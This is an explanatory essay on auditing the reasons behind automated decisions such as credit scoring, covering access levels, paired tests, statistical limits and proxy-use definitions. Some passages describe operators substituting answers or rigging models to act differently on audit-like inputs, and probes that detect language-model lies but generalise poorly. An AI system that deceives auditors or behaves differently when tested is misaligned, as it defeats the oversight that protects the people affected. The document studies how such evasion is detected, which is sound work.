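# Auditing the reasons behind automated decisions without disclosing proprietary algorithms

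## What it means to audit the reasons for a decision

Lenders, employers and public offices now leave many decisions about people wholly or partly to software. An audit of such a system is a structured examination against set criteria, which may be a law, an industry standard or claims made by the operator, the company or public body that runs the system and is responsible for it. Many audits look at results, such as how often the system errs or whether it accepts men and women at similar rates. An audit of reasons looks at what the decisions are based on. This is harder, partly because operators often treat the software as a trade secret and partly because "reason" can refer to several things that people tend to confuse.

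A hypothetical online lender asks applicants for their income, debts, postcode and how long they have lived at their address, and uses a computer model to approve or refuse personal loans based on those four answers. When it refuses one applicant and she asks why, the lender tells her only that its model is a trade secret. A regulator then sends an auditor to establish whether the lender refused her on grounds that the law allows.

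### Three questions about one refusal

The auditor can ask which information the system had, which of it affected the decision, and whether the law or the lender's own policy permits a decision on that basis.

Finding out what information the system had mostly means reading the application form, though a lender may also buy data that the applicant never sees. Finding out which information made a difference takes more work. The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, uses a common test, under which a factor made a difference if the event would not have occurred without it. For simplicity, suppose the invented lender's model is just a points table with a pass mark of 60, and the applicant scores 55. The last two columns give her total when one answer changes and the other three stay the same.

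| Information | Her points | Typical points | Maximum points | Her total with the typical figure | Her total with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 27 | 30 | 40 | 58 | 68 |
| Debts | 18 | 20 | 30 | 57 | 67 |
| Postcode | 4 | 12 | 20 | 63 | 71 |
| Time at address | 6 | 5 | 10 | 54 | 59 |

A typical postcode would have got her the loan. A typical income or typical debts would not have, but a very high income or no debts would. Even the maximum points for time at address would not have been enough alone, but ten points for it together with a typical income would have raised her score to 62. So saying that a factor "made a difference" is incomplete without saying what it is being compared with. According to Taylor, the most useful answer depends on the purpose of the inquiry. An applicant who means to reapply needs to know about her debts, which she can pay down, while an auditor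 looking for discrimination needs to know about the postcode.

A ground of a decision is a fact or inference that the system used and that made a difference to the decision. A ground is proper if the applicable law, policy or ethical standard permits it for that kind of decision, so inspecting the software alone cannot settle whether a ground is proper. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) quotes the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to use "relevant and accurate information" on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Income and debts plainly meet this requirement. Postcode is arguable, and Górski warns that neutral-looking data can introduce race or gender into a score. A postcode that did so would be a proxy, a value that predicts a protected attribute strongly enough to stand in for it.

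Even a correct finding about what made a difference can be too coarse for this judgement. Taylor imagines a mortgage application refused because the applicant lacked a long-term loan history. Loan history might count because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with affluence, which is arguably a less fair basis and more likely to entrench inequality.

A Finnish case eventually produced answers to all three questions. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* (2019) reports that the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online in July 2015. The company first told him that it didn't have to justify its decision. It then cited a score from an outside service, a practice that the EU's Court of Justice has since brought within the data protection rules on automated decisions.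 Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. The man had no record of payment defaults, so the service had scored him on factors such as place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and nobody had looked at his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited the practice, backing the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that a second Finnish authority ordered the company to give a complainant information on the logic of its automated decisions.

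### Right decisions on wrong grounds

A refusal is correct, in the sense used here, if the applicant would have failed to repay. Suppose the invented lender's applicant was about to lose her job and would have defaulted by the spring. The refusal spared the lender a loss, but the lender would have approved her loan if her postcode had been typical. If the law bars postcode as a ground, the lender decided improperly and avoided the loss by luck. Suppose the lender also refuses a second applicant because repayments on his existing debts take up most of his income. The figures are accurate and the law permits the ground, but he would have paid every instalment. That refusal is proper but mistaken, and any lender that relies on predictions will make some mistakes like it.

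A reason can rest on a true correlation and still be improper. Men in Finland default more often than women, so the scoring service gave them fewer points. The company defended its procedure on economic grounds, according to a statement by the ombudsman on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The tribunal still found discrimination.

An auditor has to check the values a lender used as well as the names of the fields, because the directive's wording requires information to be accurate as well as relevant. If a software fault drops a zero from an applicant's income, the lender bases its decision on a permitted kind of information, but the figure is wrong. In a 2022 policy document that now survives only as an archive copy, the White House described a benefits system that turned people away because of data-entry errors and other flaws, which were discovered only after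 someone demanded an explanation.

### Grounds, purposes and justifications

People's reasons for adding a field to a model can differ from how the model uses it. The hypothetical lender's engineers may have added the postcode to catch fraudulent addresses, but during training the model may have learned to mark down applicants from whole districts, whether or not anyone wanted that. Someone could also add a field out of prejudice, and the trained model could give it no weight.

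A system's purpose still deserves study. Rieke, Bogen and Robinson point out in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* that most credit scores are meant to predict the relative likelihood of a default or a similar event, not to measure a person's general responsibility or character. When employers began using the scores on job applicants, knowing that purpose gave advocates strong arguments against the practice. But evidence of purpose comes from people and documents, and it cannot replace evidence of what the system computes.

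An explanation of a decision describes how it came about, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it. *Explanability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and illustrates it with credit scoring. One of its explanations starts with a base risk score of 0.4, adds 0.2 for the applicant's low income and 0.3 for two recent defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The total of 0.8 is above the lender's limit, so the lender refuses the application. In one of the paper's justifications, the lender cites a debt-to-income ratio above 45%, a credit policy that follows a national regulation against over-indebtedness, and the need to hold all applicants to the same standard. Someone could understand the calculation perfectly and still think the limit unfair, or accept the rule without knowing how the score was calculated.

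Górski thinks consumers need justification. He argues that people expect a judge to explain a ruling with the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not with the judge's neuron firing patterns. A credit applicant can't act on weights and formulas. Muralidharan, Savulescu and a co-author likewise hold that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness and trust than openness about how an algorithm works internally.

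This argument is persuasive for the applicant but leaves a gap for the auditor. The hypothetical lender could justify its refusal by telling the applicant that her debts are high, that the law permits refusals for high debts, and that other lenders refuse people like her. All of this could be true even if the lender refused her because of her postcode. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) closes this gap by defining the explanation as part of the justification. Under that definition, a good reason that played no part in the decision does not justify it.

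### What the auditor would hold

How thoroughly an auditor can check the justification for a decision depends on the auditor's access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor of the invented lender can submit real or made-up applications and see only whether each is approved or refused. The auditor could resubmit the applicant's details with a different postcode but would not see the points.

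White-box access also lets the auditor see the code, the model's weights (numbers learned in training that determine how it treats each answer) and the internal values it computes between receiving an application and making a decision. The auditor could then see how the 55 points add up.

Outside-the-box access covers material about the system. For this lender, that would mean the records of past borrowers used in training, the design documents in which someone proposed the postcode field, and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues also include source code, but the lender's code helps process each application, so it is better grouped with the weights.

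White-box and outside-the-box access do not substitute for each other. An auditor who has only the weights can see that a postcode lowers the score but not why anyone included it. An auditor who has only the documents knows what the team intended and tested, but must trust the team about the rest. Casper and colleagues call partial forms of access grey-box, such as a view of some internal values but not others. They conclude that properly interpreting an audit's result requires knowing what access the auditor had.

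### Why the lender wants secrecy

EU and US law both define a trade secret, at its core, as information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and lasts as long as the secrecy does, but it gives no protection against a rival who independently works out the same thing. The invented lender can plausibly claim the weights, the pass mark and the training data as trade secrets, but not the four questions on its form, since every applicant reads them.

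The lender's most obvious worry is that a competitor with the weights could immediately run the same model without having made the bad loans the lender learned from. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe protecting proprietary technology and data as a key concern for companies and the reason they limit and control auditors' access.

Another argument for secrecy is that disclosure would help people game the system. An applicant who knew that the best postcodes earn 16 points more than hers could give a cousin's address. This worry applies mainly to answers that people can fake. If applicants pay off debts to raise their scores, the lender has no cause to complain. Courts do not always accept the argument. Rieke and colleagues report that the US Federal Highway Administration refused to release the source code of its safety ratings for trucking firms,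 partly because disclosure might help firms get around the law, but a judge ordered the release.

The training set also contains the incomes, debts and defaults of past borrowers, who never agreed to share this personal data with outsiders. Cen and Alur note that opening up datasets creates privacy and security risks, and that EU regulators must limit their own handling of such data to what is necessary and proportionate. These concerns are part of their case for making black-box access the minimum for every auditor, since it does not expose the training data or the system's internals. They concede that black-box access cannot reveal the developers' intentions and that some audits will need more access.

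These are all reasons to keep the model from rivals, applicants and the public. They are much weaker reasons to keep it from an auditor who is bound by confidentiality, though every extra person with a copy adds some risk of a leak.

### Do grounds matter if the outcomes are good?

Suppose the invented lender has few defaults and similar approval rates across groups. Some philosophers would consider that sufficient. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, for practical reasons as much as principled ones. She argues that in complex models, information about what made a difference may not be available, and that a machine has no motives to disclose. A full right to explanation would also subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, she thinks that warrants a political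 response, even if nobody has looked for the cause inside the system. She admits that a developed version of her view would still have to show how information about outcomes can protect fairness and individual autonomy.

The reasons for a decision matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes, because they are evidence about future outcomes. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Katherine Strandburg (2019) observes that a model can fail on cases unlike those in its training data, and that people who cannot examine its logic will struggle to foresee where. The lender's use of postcodes, for example, may work well until a district changes.

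On a stronger view, reasons matter in themselves, and a decider owes people proper grounds whatever the results. Strandburg argues that the law demands reasons from officials precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias, so the opacity of human minds does not excuse opaque algorithms. Having to state reasons exposes loopholes and makes prejudice harder to hide. She also argues that an authority that gives no reasons fails to respect citizens, because it treats them as objects. She concedes that this argument has less force against a private lender, whose applicants do not set its goals as citizens set a government's, although anti-discrimination law and ordinary norms of fair treatment still bind the lender. *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) bases the duty on the relation between the decider and the person. It argues that deciders owe people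 a certain kind of consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate that duty. A lender that rejects an applicant because of her postcode has arguably not considered her at all, even if she would have defaulted.

Taylor's point about clouds does little to undermine an audit of grounds, which identifies the facts and inferences that changed the output, not the model's motives. The operator has to answer for those facts and inferences. Taylor's doubt about whether anyone can extract that information is more serious, and it is an empirical question. In regulated fields, legislators have often already made rules about the basis of a decision. A lender with excellent results can still breach a rule that it must assess credit on financial information, or must not refuse people because of their gender or language.

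## What tests of inputs and outputs can and cannot show

An auditor with only black-box access can prove that a particular answer on the hypothetical lender's form changed a decision, and measure how differently the system treats two groups of people. Black-box tests give much weaker evidence that a system never does something.

### Changing one answer at a time

The most direct test is to submit the same application twice with one answer changed. When the auditor gives the refused applicant a typical postcode, the system approves her loan. Because nothing else changed, the auditor knows that the postcode changed the decision, even without seeing her score. The Finnish finding that a man would have got credit if he had been a woman has the same form.

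A single pair of inputs can be enough to prove a breach. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) describe a type of audit that searches for a counterexample to a precisely worded rule. One example is the rule that two people who differ only in race must get the same decision. They compare this test to the way associations send testers to nightclubs. An auditor who finds a pair that breaks the rule only has to show the two inputs and the two decisions.

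Finding no difference proves much less than finding one, because an input can affect the score without changing the decision. If the auditor changes only the applicant's time at her address, the invented lender refuses her every time, even though time at address counts towards every score. Another applicant with 57 points, six of them for time at address, would pass if those six became ten. To detect this influence, the auditor has to test applicants close to the pass mark or change two answers at once.

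The auditor can also change only what the form asks for. The hypothetical lender doesn't ask about gender, so the auditor can't submit two applications that differ only in gender, even if the model has learned to infer something close to gender from the other answers.

### Measuring a gap between groups

To compare groups, the auditor needs many applications and an independent way to know which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose the auditor submits applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the invented lender approves 600 of the men and 520 of the women. The gap is eight percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Le Merrer and colleagues cite a well-known real example. Researchers ran a balanced set of photographs through three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, and the systems did 8.1% to 20.6% worse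 on women than on men.

Some laws require little more than this. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, which reports selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Cen and Alur doubt that such an audit needs more than black-box access and suitable test data, because the law concerns the outcome, not the process. But a gap in rates doesn't show its cause. The invented lender's eight-point gap could come from differences in income, which it may legally consider, or from the postcodes.

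### What a clean run of tests is worth

Suppose the auditor tests a random sample of the invented lender's applications and finds no violations of some rule. If a fraction *p* of all applications would reveal a violation, the chance that *n* random tests find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *p* equals 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is roughly a 95% upper limit on the violation rate. After 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%, so a system that makes a million decisions could still break the rule 1,000 times.

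Medical researchers use this formula, known as the rule of three, to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding that a treatment does not cause a harm because none was observed. Le Merrer and colleagues give a tighter limit for audits, a violation rate below 1/*n*, but a system that violated the audited rule at exactly that rate would pass all *n* tests about 37% of the time.

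Violations may also be concentrated in one group. If the invented lender's model refused everyone from a small district that supplies 0.1% of its applicants, a random sample of 3,000 applicants would include three from that district on average, but about one sample in twenty would include none. The limit holds only for the population that the auditor sampled. If the auditor makes up the applications, the auditor learns little about real applicants from a test that finds no violations.

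An auditor must also decide what to assume when the evidence is thin. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only on strong evidence. An auditor who presumes that the operator complies will keep that presumption when data is scarce, so the operator gains by handing over as little as possible. Presuming non-compliance reverses the incentive, because the operator must then supply enough evidence to clear itself.

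The rules under Local Law 144 require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify what the auditor should presume. Cen and Alur point out that this matters because a significant result can reject a presumption but not confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer whose software complies cannot produce a significant result, however much data it provides.

### Too many cases to try

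An auditor could in principle avoid sampling by trying every possible application. A form with 20 yes/no questions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications. Each differs from 20 others in exactly one answer, which makes 10,485,760 distinct pairs. A computer that submitted 1,000 applications a second would finish in under 18 minutes, and the auditor could then compare all the pairs without submitting anything more.

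Each extra yes/no question doubles the number of possible applications, so testing every combination of answers to 40 such questions would take the same computer about 35 years. Questions about amounts increase the number faster. Suppose the invented lender records income and debts to the nearest thousand up to 200,000, accepts 10,000 postcodes and counts up to 50 years at an address. Its four questions then allow about 20.6 billion applications, which would take roughly eight months of continuous testing. Each input to a system that classifies small colour photographs consists of about 150,000 numbers, while Le Merrer and colleagues put a typical auditor's budget at a few hundred queries.

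Auditors can make better use of a small budget by choosing each test application based on the earlier answers, for instance to home in on the pass mark. Cen and Alur expect this to catch more violations at the same rate of false alarms. But the rule of three then no longer applies, because it assumes random tests.

### Behaviour that has not yet appeared

An auditor who had tested the system on every possible application would still be assuming that it will answer the same way next time. Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) argue in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* that testing cannot justify this assumption. They describe a system as the set of behaviours it can exhibit, where a behaviour can be as simple as an input paired with an output. A test reveals some of these behaviours, so the tester can conclude only that the system is one of those that could have produced the results.

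One of the candidates is an imaginary system that can give any output to any input, so no test result can eliminate it. The tester can therefore never rule out a behaviour that has not yet appeared. The paper calls this the indistinguishability condition. The argument holds even if the tester could run infinitely many tests. If the invented lender's system approves an application on Monday, that approval does not rule out a refusal of the same application on Tuesday.

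Torabi Dashti and Basin distinguish prohibitions, which forbid a system to do certain things, from obligations, which require it to be able to do certain things. Tests can show that a system breaches a prohibition or meets an obligation, but they cannot show that it complies with a prohibition or fails an obligation. One approved loan to someone from a poor district would prove that the invented lender's system can approve such loans, but an auditor could not use tests to prove that the system never refuses anyone because of a postcode.

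Testers usually assume that a system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Under that assumption, one test is enough to settle each case. But tests cannot establish determinism, because it is itself a prohibition on different outputs for the same input. The auditor needs other evidence, such as an examination of the code, though Torabi Dashti and Basin warn that even this can be hard when several programs run at once.

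The paired test also assumes that the system gives identical applications the same answer. If the invented lender's system decided borderline cases partly at random, a refusal followed by an approval would not prove that the postcode made the difference. An auditor can reduce this risk by submitting each version several times.

This does not contradict the rule of three, because Torabi Dashti and Basin's theory does not cover probabilistic guarantees. An auditor who assumes that the system will keep behaving as it did during the tests can still calculate an upper limit on the rate of violations, but the tests cannot justify that assumption.

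### Whether the answers are genuine

Auditors also have to trust that they are testing the system that decides real applications. An operator that recognised the auditor's queries could send them to a more lenient model or alter the answers before returning them. The test's reliability therefore depends partly on how easily an auditor could notice this.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied this as one of three audit tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor had and how much computing power went into the analysis. In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to give a verdict based on what the auditor can see. They trained and scored a probe for every combination of the three resources, running each combination 64 times.

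The audited models are also neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a series of hidden layers that hold intermediate values. The researchers started with the output alone, then revealed the layers one by one, working backward.

| | Gap between groups | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must find | The difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
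| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
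| Computing power | 500 to 200,000 probe parameters | 500 to 100,000 probe parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 probe parameters |

Seeing inside the model hardly improved estimates of the gap between groups. Extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and with reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

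To test whether probes could detect substituted answers, the researchers had the simulated developer answer each query with the model's response to a similar input that had received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the predictions scored about 0.50, and neither more queries nor larger probes helped, because a bare yes or no doesn't show which input produced it.

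Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.69, although it includes probes that learned from a single query per model. The simulated developer was also fairly cooperative, because it handed over the real internal values for the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues expect faking many layers to be harder for a developer than flipping an answer, but they did not test wholly invented internal values.

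The third task is detecting deception, which would matter if the invented lender had a language model write to applicants about their refusals. The researchers used an existing collection of transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true and hidden instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98.

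These results did not carry over well to other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who has announced a harmful purpose. In one setting, where models gave a different answer than they did under neutral conditions, scores for two models fell to about 0.5. More training data often slightly lowered scores on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes were learning features specific to the kind they were trained on.

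The researchers trained the small, five-input classifiers in the first two tasks on synthetic data, so the numbers may not hold for a working credit model. They could also train their probes on examples where they knew the truth, which an auditor facing an uncooperative lender would rarely have. But a better method than their probes might get more information from the same access.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, since an auditor with less of one can sometimes compensate with more of another. This is sensible for measuring gaps between groups. But when the model's predictions were suspect, no number of extra queries made up for seeing only those predictions, and an auditor who uses paired tests to identify a lender's reasons needs the predictions to be genuine.

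### Learning from past decisions alone

Sometimes an auditor cannot submit new inputs and has only a file of past applications and decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act often leaves regulators in this position, with a right to see a system's data but not to try new inputs. The paper's method, also called Rule of Thumb, uses such a file to produce an explanation for each decision.

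It does so by fitting a simple points system that imitates the real decisions. For the invented lender, the formula would be

estimated chance of approval = *F*(*G* + points for income + points for debts + points for postcode + points for time at address)

where *G* is a starting value for an applicant about whom nothing is known and *F* converts the total into a probability. While fitting the formula, the computer repeatedly hides a random selection of the answers, so the points for each answer have to be useful whichever others are available. The points for the applicant's postcode then indicate how far someone who was trying to predict the lender's decision should, on average, change the prediction on learning that postcode.

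Rawal and colleagues used Rule of Thumb to repeat an investigation of Amazon's product rankings by the news site The Markup. The journalists had no access to the ranking system, so they trained a stand-in model on data collected from the website and analysed that instead. Rawal and colleagues built several stand-ins with similar accuracy, from 69% to 72%. Amazon's ownership of the brand was the most important factor in all of them, but the order of the factors below it differed, so Amazon could have attributed any unfavourable finding to the choice of stand-in. Rule of Thumb does not require a stand-in that an auditor can query. It also ranked brand ownership first, and it gave considerable weight to whether Amazon was the seller, which the earlier analysis had missed.

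Relying on real decisions also protects against models rigged to behave differently in artificial cases. Rawal and colleagues tested models that decided by race or gender in realistic cases and by some irrelevant factor in artificial ones. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that submit artificial variations of a case, ranked the real factor first no more than 5% of the time in all but one experiment. Rule of Thumb did so more than 89% of the time in every experiment. An auditor who changes one answer at a time on an application could be misled in the same way as LIME and SHAP, because the changed application may also look artificial.

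However, the method measures how well a factor predicts decisions, and a factor can predict a decision without having influenced it. In another experiment, a language model chose candidates for IT jobs from summaries of their résumés. Rawal and colleagues added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the data for the explanation, though the language model had not received them as separate inputs, and found that these factors had little predictive value. That result is useful, but a high value would have been ambiguous. If women who applied to the invented lender had lower incomes than men, gender would help to predict refusals even if the model considered only income.

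A factor can also influence decisions without helping to predict them on its own. Suppose the invented lender's model favours long-standing residents in half of its districts and newcomers in the other half, and both kinds of applicant are equally common in every district. An applicant's district and length of residence would both affect the decision, but neither would help predict it without the other. Because the formula only adds up separate points for each answer, it would give both answers a value near zero.

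Rawal and colleagues argue that competition law does not always require proof of cause, so evidence of prediction can be enough to show that a platform favours its own products. Such evidence cannot by itself identify a ground for a decision, because a ground by definition made a difference to the decision. The file of past decisions also usually comes from the operator, and auditors using this method cannot check whether it is complete or accurate.

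### Why black-box access is still the minimum

Despite these limits, Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because it provides evidence about the system that makes the decisions. Training data does not, because developers can build many models from the same data, and these can differ in accuracy and in how fairly they treat people. A description of the training process, or of a model's design without its weights, has the same limitation.

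An auditor can run black-box tests before a system goes into use and can try situations that have not yet come up, such as a sudden fall in everyone's income. Since the tests don't depend on how the system works, a regulator can run the same ones on every lender whose system takes the same kinds of input, and can repeat them after a lender replaces its model. Black-box tests also work better on software than on people. To test a company's human recruiters this way, an auditor would have to gather them all and ask them to judge a set of applications, and the recruiters could easily hide their real preferences.

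Cen and Alur go further and say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong when the operator has something to hide. In the same paper, they list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work, and Cen also co-authored the 2026 study in which probes that saw only predictions could not detect substituted answers. The case for black-box access as a minimum still holds, since documents can mislead too, but the auditor needs separate assurance that the system under test is the one in use.

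Tests of inputs and outputs may not show what the decisions are based on. A rule about outcomes, like New York's, concerns only the system's outputs, but a ban on deciding on certain grounds also concerns how the system reaches its decisions. Two programs can give the same answer to every possible application while working in different ways. This difficulty is central to an impossibility theorem about proxy use.

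## Why identical behaviour can rest on different grounds

Proxy use occurs when a program computes a proxy as an intermediate step and that step influences the output. Researchers and lawyers define the broader term "proxy discrimination" in several ways. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) recounts that American lawyers originally applied the term to people who deliberately chose a stand-in for a protected attribute. A trained model, however, can rely on a stand-in that nobody chose. Tschantz (2022) compares the definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and treats two elements as basic: a value can predict the protected attribute, and the model uses it.

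In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues made both elements measurable. They also proved that no definition of proxy use based on inputs and outputs alone can combine four properties that most people would expect of it.

### Four retailers

In 2012 the US department store Target drew criticism for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, and marketing baby products to them. Datta and colleagues use this case to construct four imaginary retailers that advertise baby products. In their example, customers who buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion are pregnant, and customers who buy alcohol or camping gear are not. Whether a customer looks at advertisements is unrelated to pregnancy.

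Suppose each retailer has 1,000 customers. Each product has 250 buyers, and half of them look at advertisements.

| Retailer | Who gets the advertisements | Pregnant customers (of 500) | Other customers (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Customers whose pharmacy records show a pregnancy | 500 | 0 |
| Inferred use | Buyers of vitamins or lotion | 500 | 0 |
| No use | Buyers of vitamins or alcohol | 250 | 250 |
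| Masked use | Buyers of vitamins or lotion who look at advertisements, and buyers of alcohol or camping gear who don't | 250 | 250 |

Two retailers send advertisements to exactly the same customers, but one uses pharmacy records to identify pregnant customers and the other infers pregnancy without them. An auditor can expose the use of pharmacy records by changing only the record and checking whether the advertisements change. This test can't detect the inference, because the second retailer's program doesn't receive the record. The auditor can detect it by comparing the advertisements sent to pregnant customers with those sent to others.

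This comparison cannot distinguish masked use from no use. The masked retailer's customers fall into four groups of 250, according to whether they are pregnant and whether they look at advertisements. The retailer advertises to pregnant customers who look at advertisements and to other customers who don't. Half of the pregnant customers and half of the rest get advertisements, so knowing who got one reveals nothing about who is pregnant. But the advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant are only camouflage. Those customers ignore them, so all 250 people who see an advertisement are pregnant.

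An auditor who split the customers by engagement would find the scheme at once. Among customers who look at advertisements, every pregnant customer gets one and nobody else does, and the pattern is reversed among those who don't look. But it is hard to know which split to try, because 20 yes/no facts about each customer can define about 3.5 billion subgroups, since each fact can be yes, no or left out.

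A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), sets the examples in a bank. In its example of masking, the bank uses postcodes to identify white applicants and offers them loans. To hide this, it also offers loans to other people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline.

### Measuring a proxy and its influence

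To find masked use, Datta and colleagues divide a program into a step and everything that happens after it. They measure how well the result of the step, *X*, matches the protected attribute, *Z*:

strength = 1 − (*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)) / *H*(*X*,*Z*)

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a known fact has an entropy of zero. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Z* is known, *H*(*Z*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains about *Z* once *X* is known, and *H*(*X*,*Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. Strength runs from 0, when *X* and *Z* are unrelated, to 1, when knowing either one determines the other.

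In the masked retailer's program, the step checks whether the customer bought vitamins or lotion. Knowing either the result or whether the customer is pregnant is enough to infer the other, so both conditional entropies are zero. The joint entropy is one bit, because half of the customers are pregnant. The strength is therefore 1 − (0 + 0)/1 = 1. For the final decision to advertise, the strength is 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0, because the decision is independent of whether the customer is pregnant.

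Influence measures how often the step matters. The auditor takes a random customer, replaces the result of the step with the result for another random customer, and runs the rest of the program:

influence = Pr(*rest*(*c*, *step*(*c*)) ≠ *rest*(*c*, *step*(*c*′)))

Here *c* and *c*′ are the two customers. Reversing the answer to the masked retailer's question would change the outcome for every customer. But the two customers give the same answer half of the time, so the replacement changes half of the outcomes and the influence is 0.5. A program has proxy use if some step exceeds the auditor's thresholds for strength and influence.

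A proxy's strength depends on prediction in both directions because, with enough data about a person, some combination of inputs will predict almost any attribute. The product a customer bought reveals a pregnancy, but it isn't a perfect proxy because a pregnancy doesn't predict which of two products the customer bought. The innocent retailer checks whether a customer bought vitamins or alcohol, and that step has a strength of 0.

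This protection weakens when the auditor looks for imperfect proxies. The product itself has a strength of 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and its influence in the innocent retailer's program is also 0.5. An auditor who set both thresholds at 0.1 would flag that program.

The measure can also understate how much a value reveals. Suppose the invented lender's applicants come equally from 10,000 postcodes and belong to two equally large ethnic groups, with only one group in each postcode. An applicant's postcode would then reveal their group, but its strength would be only about 0.08, because knowing the group does little to identify the postcode. Tschantz makes the same point about lockers in single-sex changing rooms, where a locker number reveals its user's sex but can't be worked out from it. Datta and colleagues told him that they would not call the locker itself a proxy, but that a program could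 use the locker number to compute one, the room the locker is in. This reply works only if the program includes that computation.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

The impossibility theorem concerns definitions that consider only which output a program gives for each input, and the population it serves. Datta and colleagues list four properties that such a definition should have:

- **Explicit use:** A program has proxy use if it receives the protected attribute and changing that input alone can change the output.
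- **Preprocessing:** If a program with proxy use receives a value that it could work out exactly from its other inputs, a version that works out the value for itself also has proxy use.
- **Dummy:** Adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference to whether a program has proxy use.
- **Independence:** A program has no proxy use if its inputs, taken together, reveal nothing about the protected attribute.

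No definition of this kind can have all four properties. The proof uses exclusive or (xor). *X* xor *Z* is 1 if exactly one of *X* and *Z* is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose *Z* is 1 for pregnant customers and *X* is 1 for customers with odd account numbers. Each is 1 for half of the customers, and the two are unrelated. The retailer's files also contain a code *Y*, equal to *X* xor *Z*. The retailer advertises to a customer when *Y* xor *Z* is 1.

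| *X* (odd account number) | *Z* (pregnant) | *Y* = *X* xor *Z* | *Y* xor *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the same as the first because applying *Z* twice has no effect. The proof rewrites the program in stages, and one of the properties determines the verdict at each stage.

| Inputs | Output | Proxy use of pregnancy? | Property |
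|---|---|---|---|
| *Y*, *Z* | *Y* xor *Z* | Yes | Explicit use |
| *Y*, *Z*, *X* | *Y* xor *Z* | Yes | Dummy, since the program ignores *X* |
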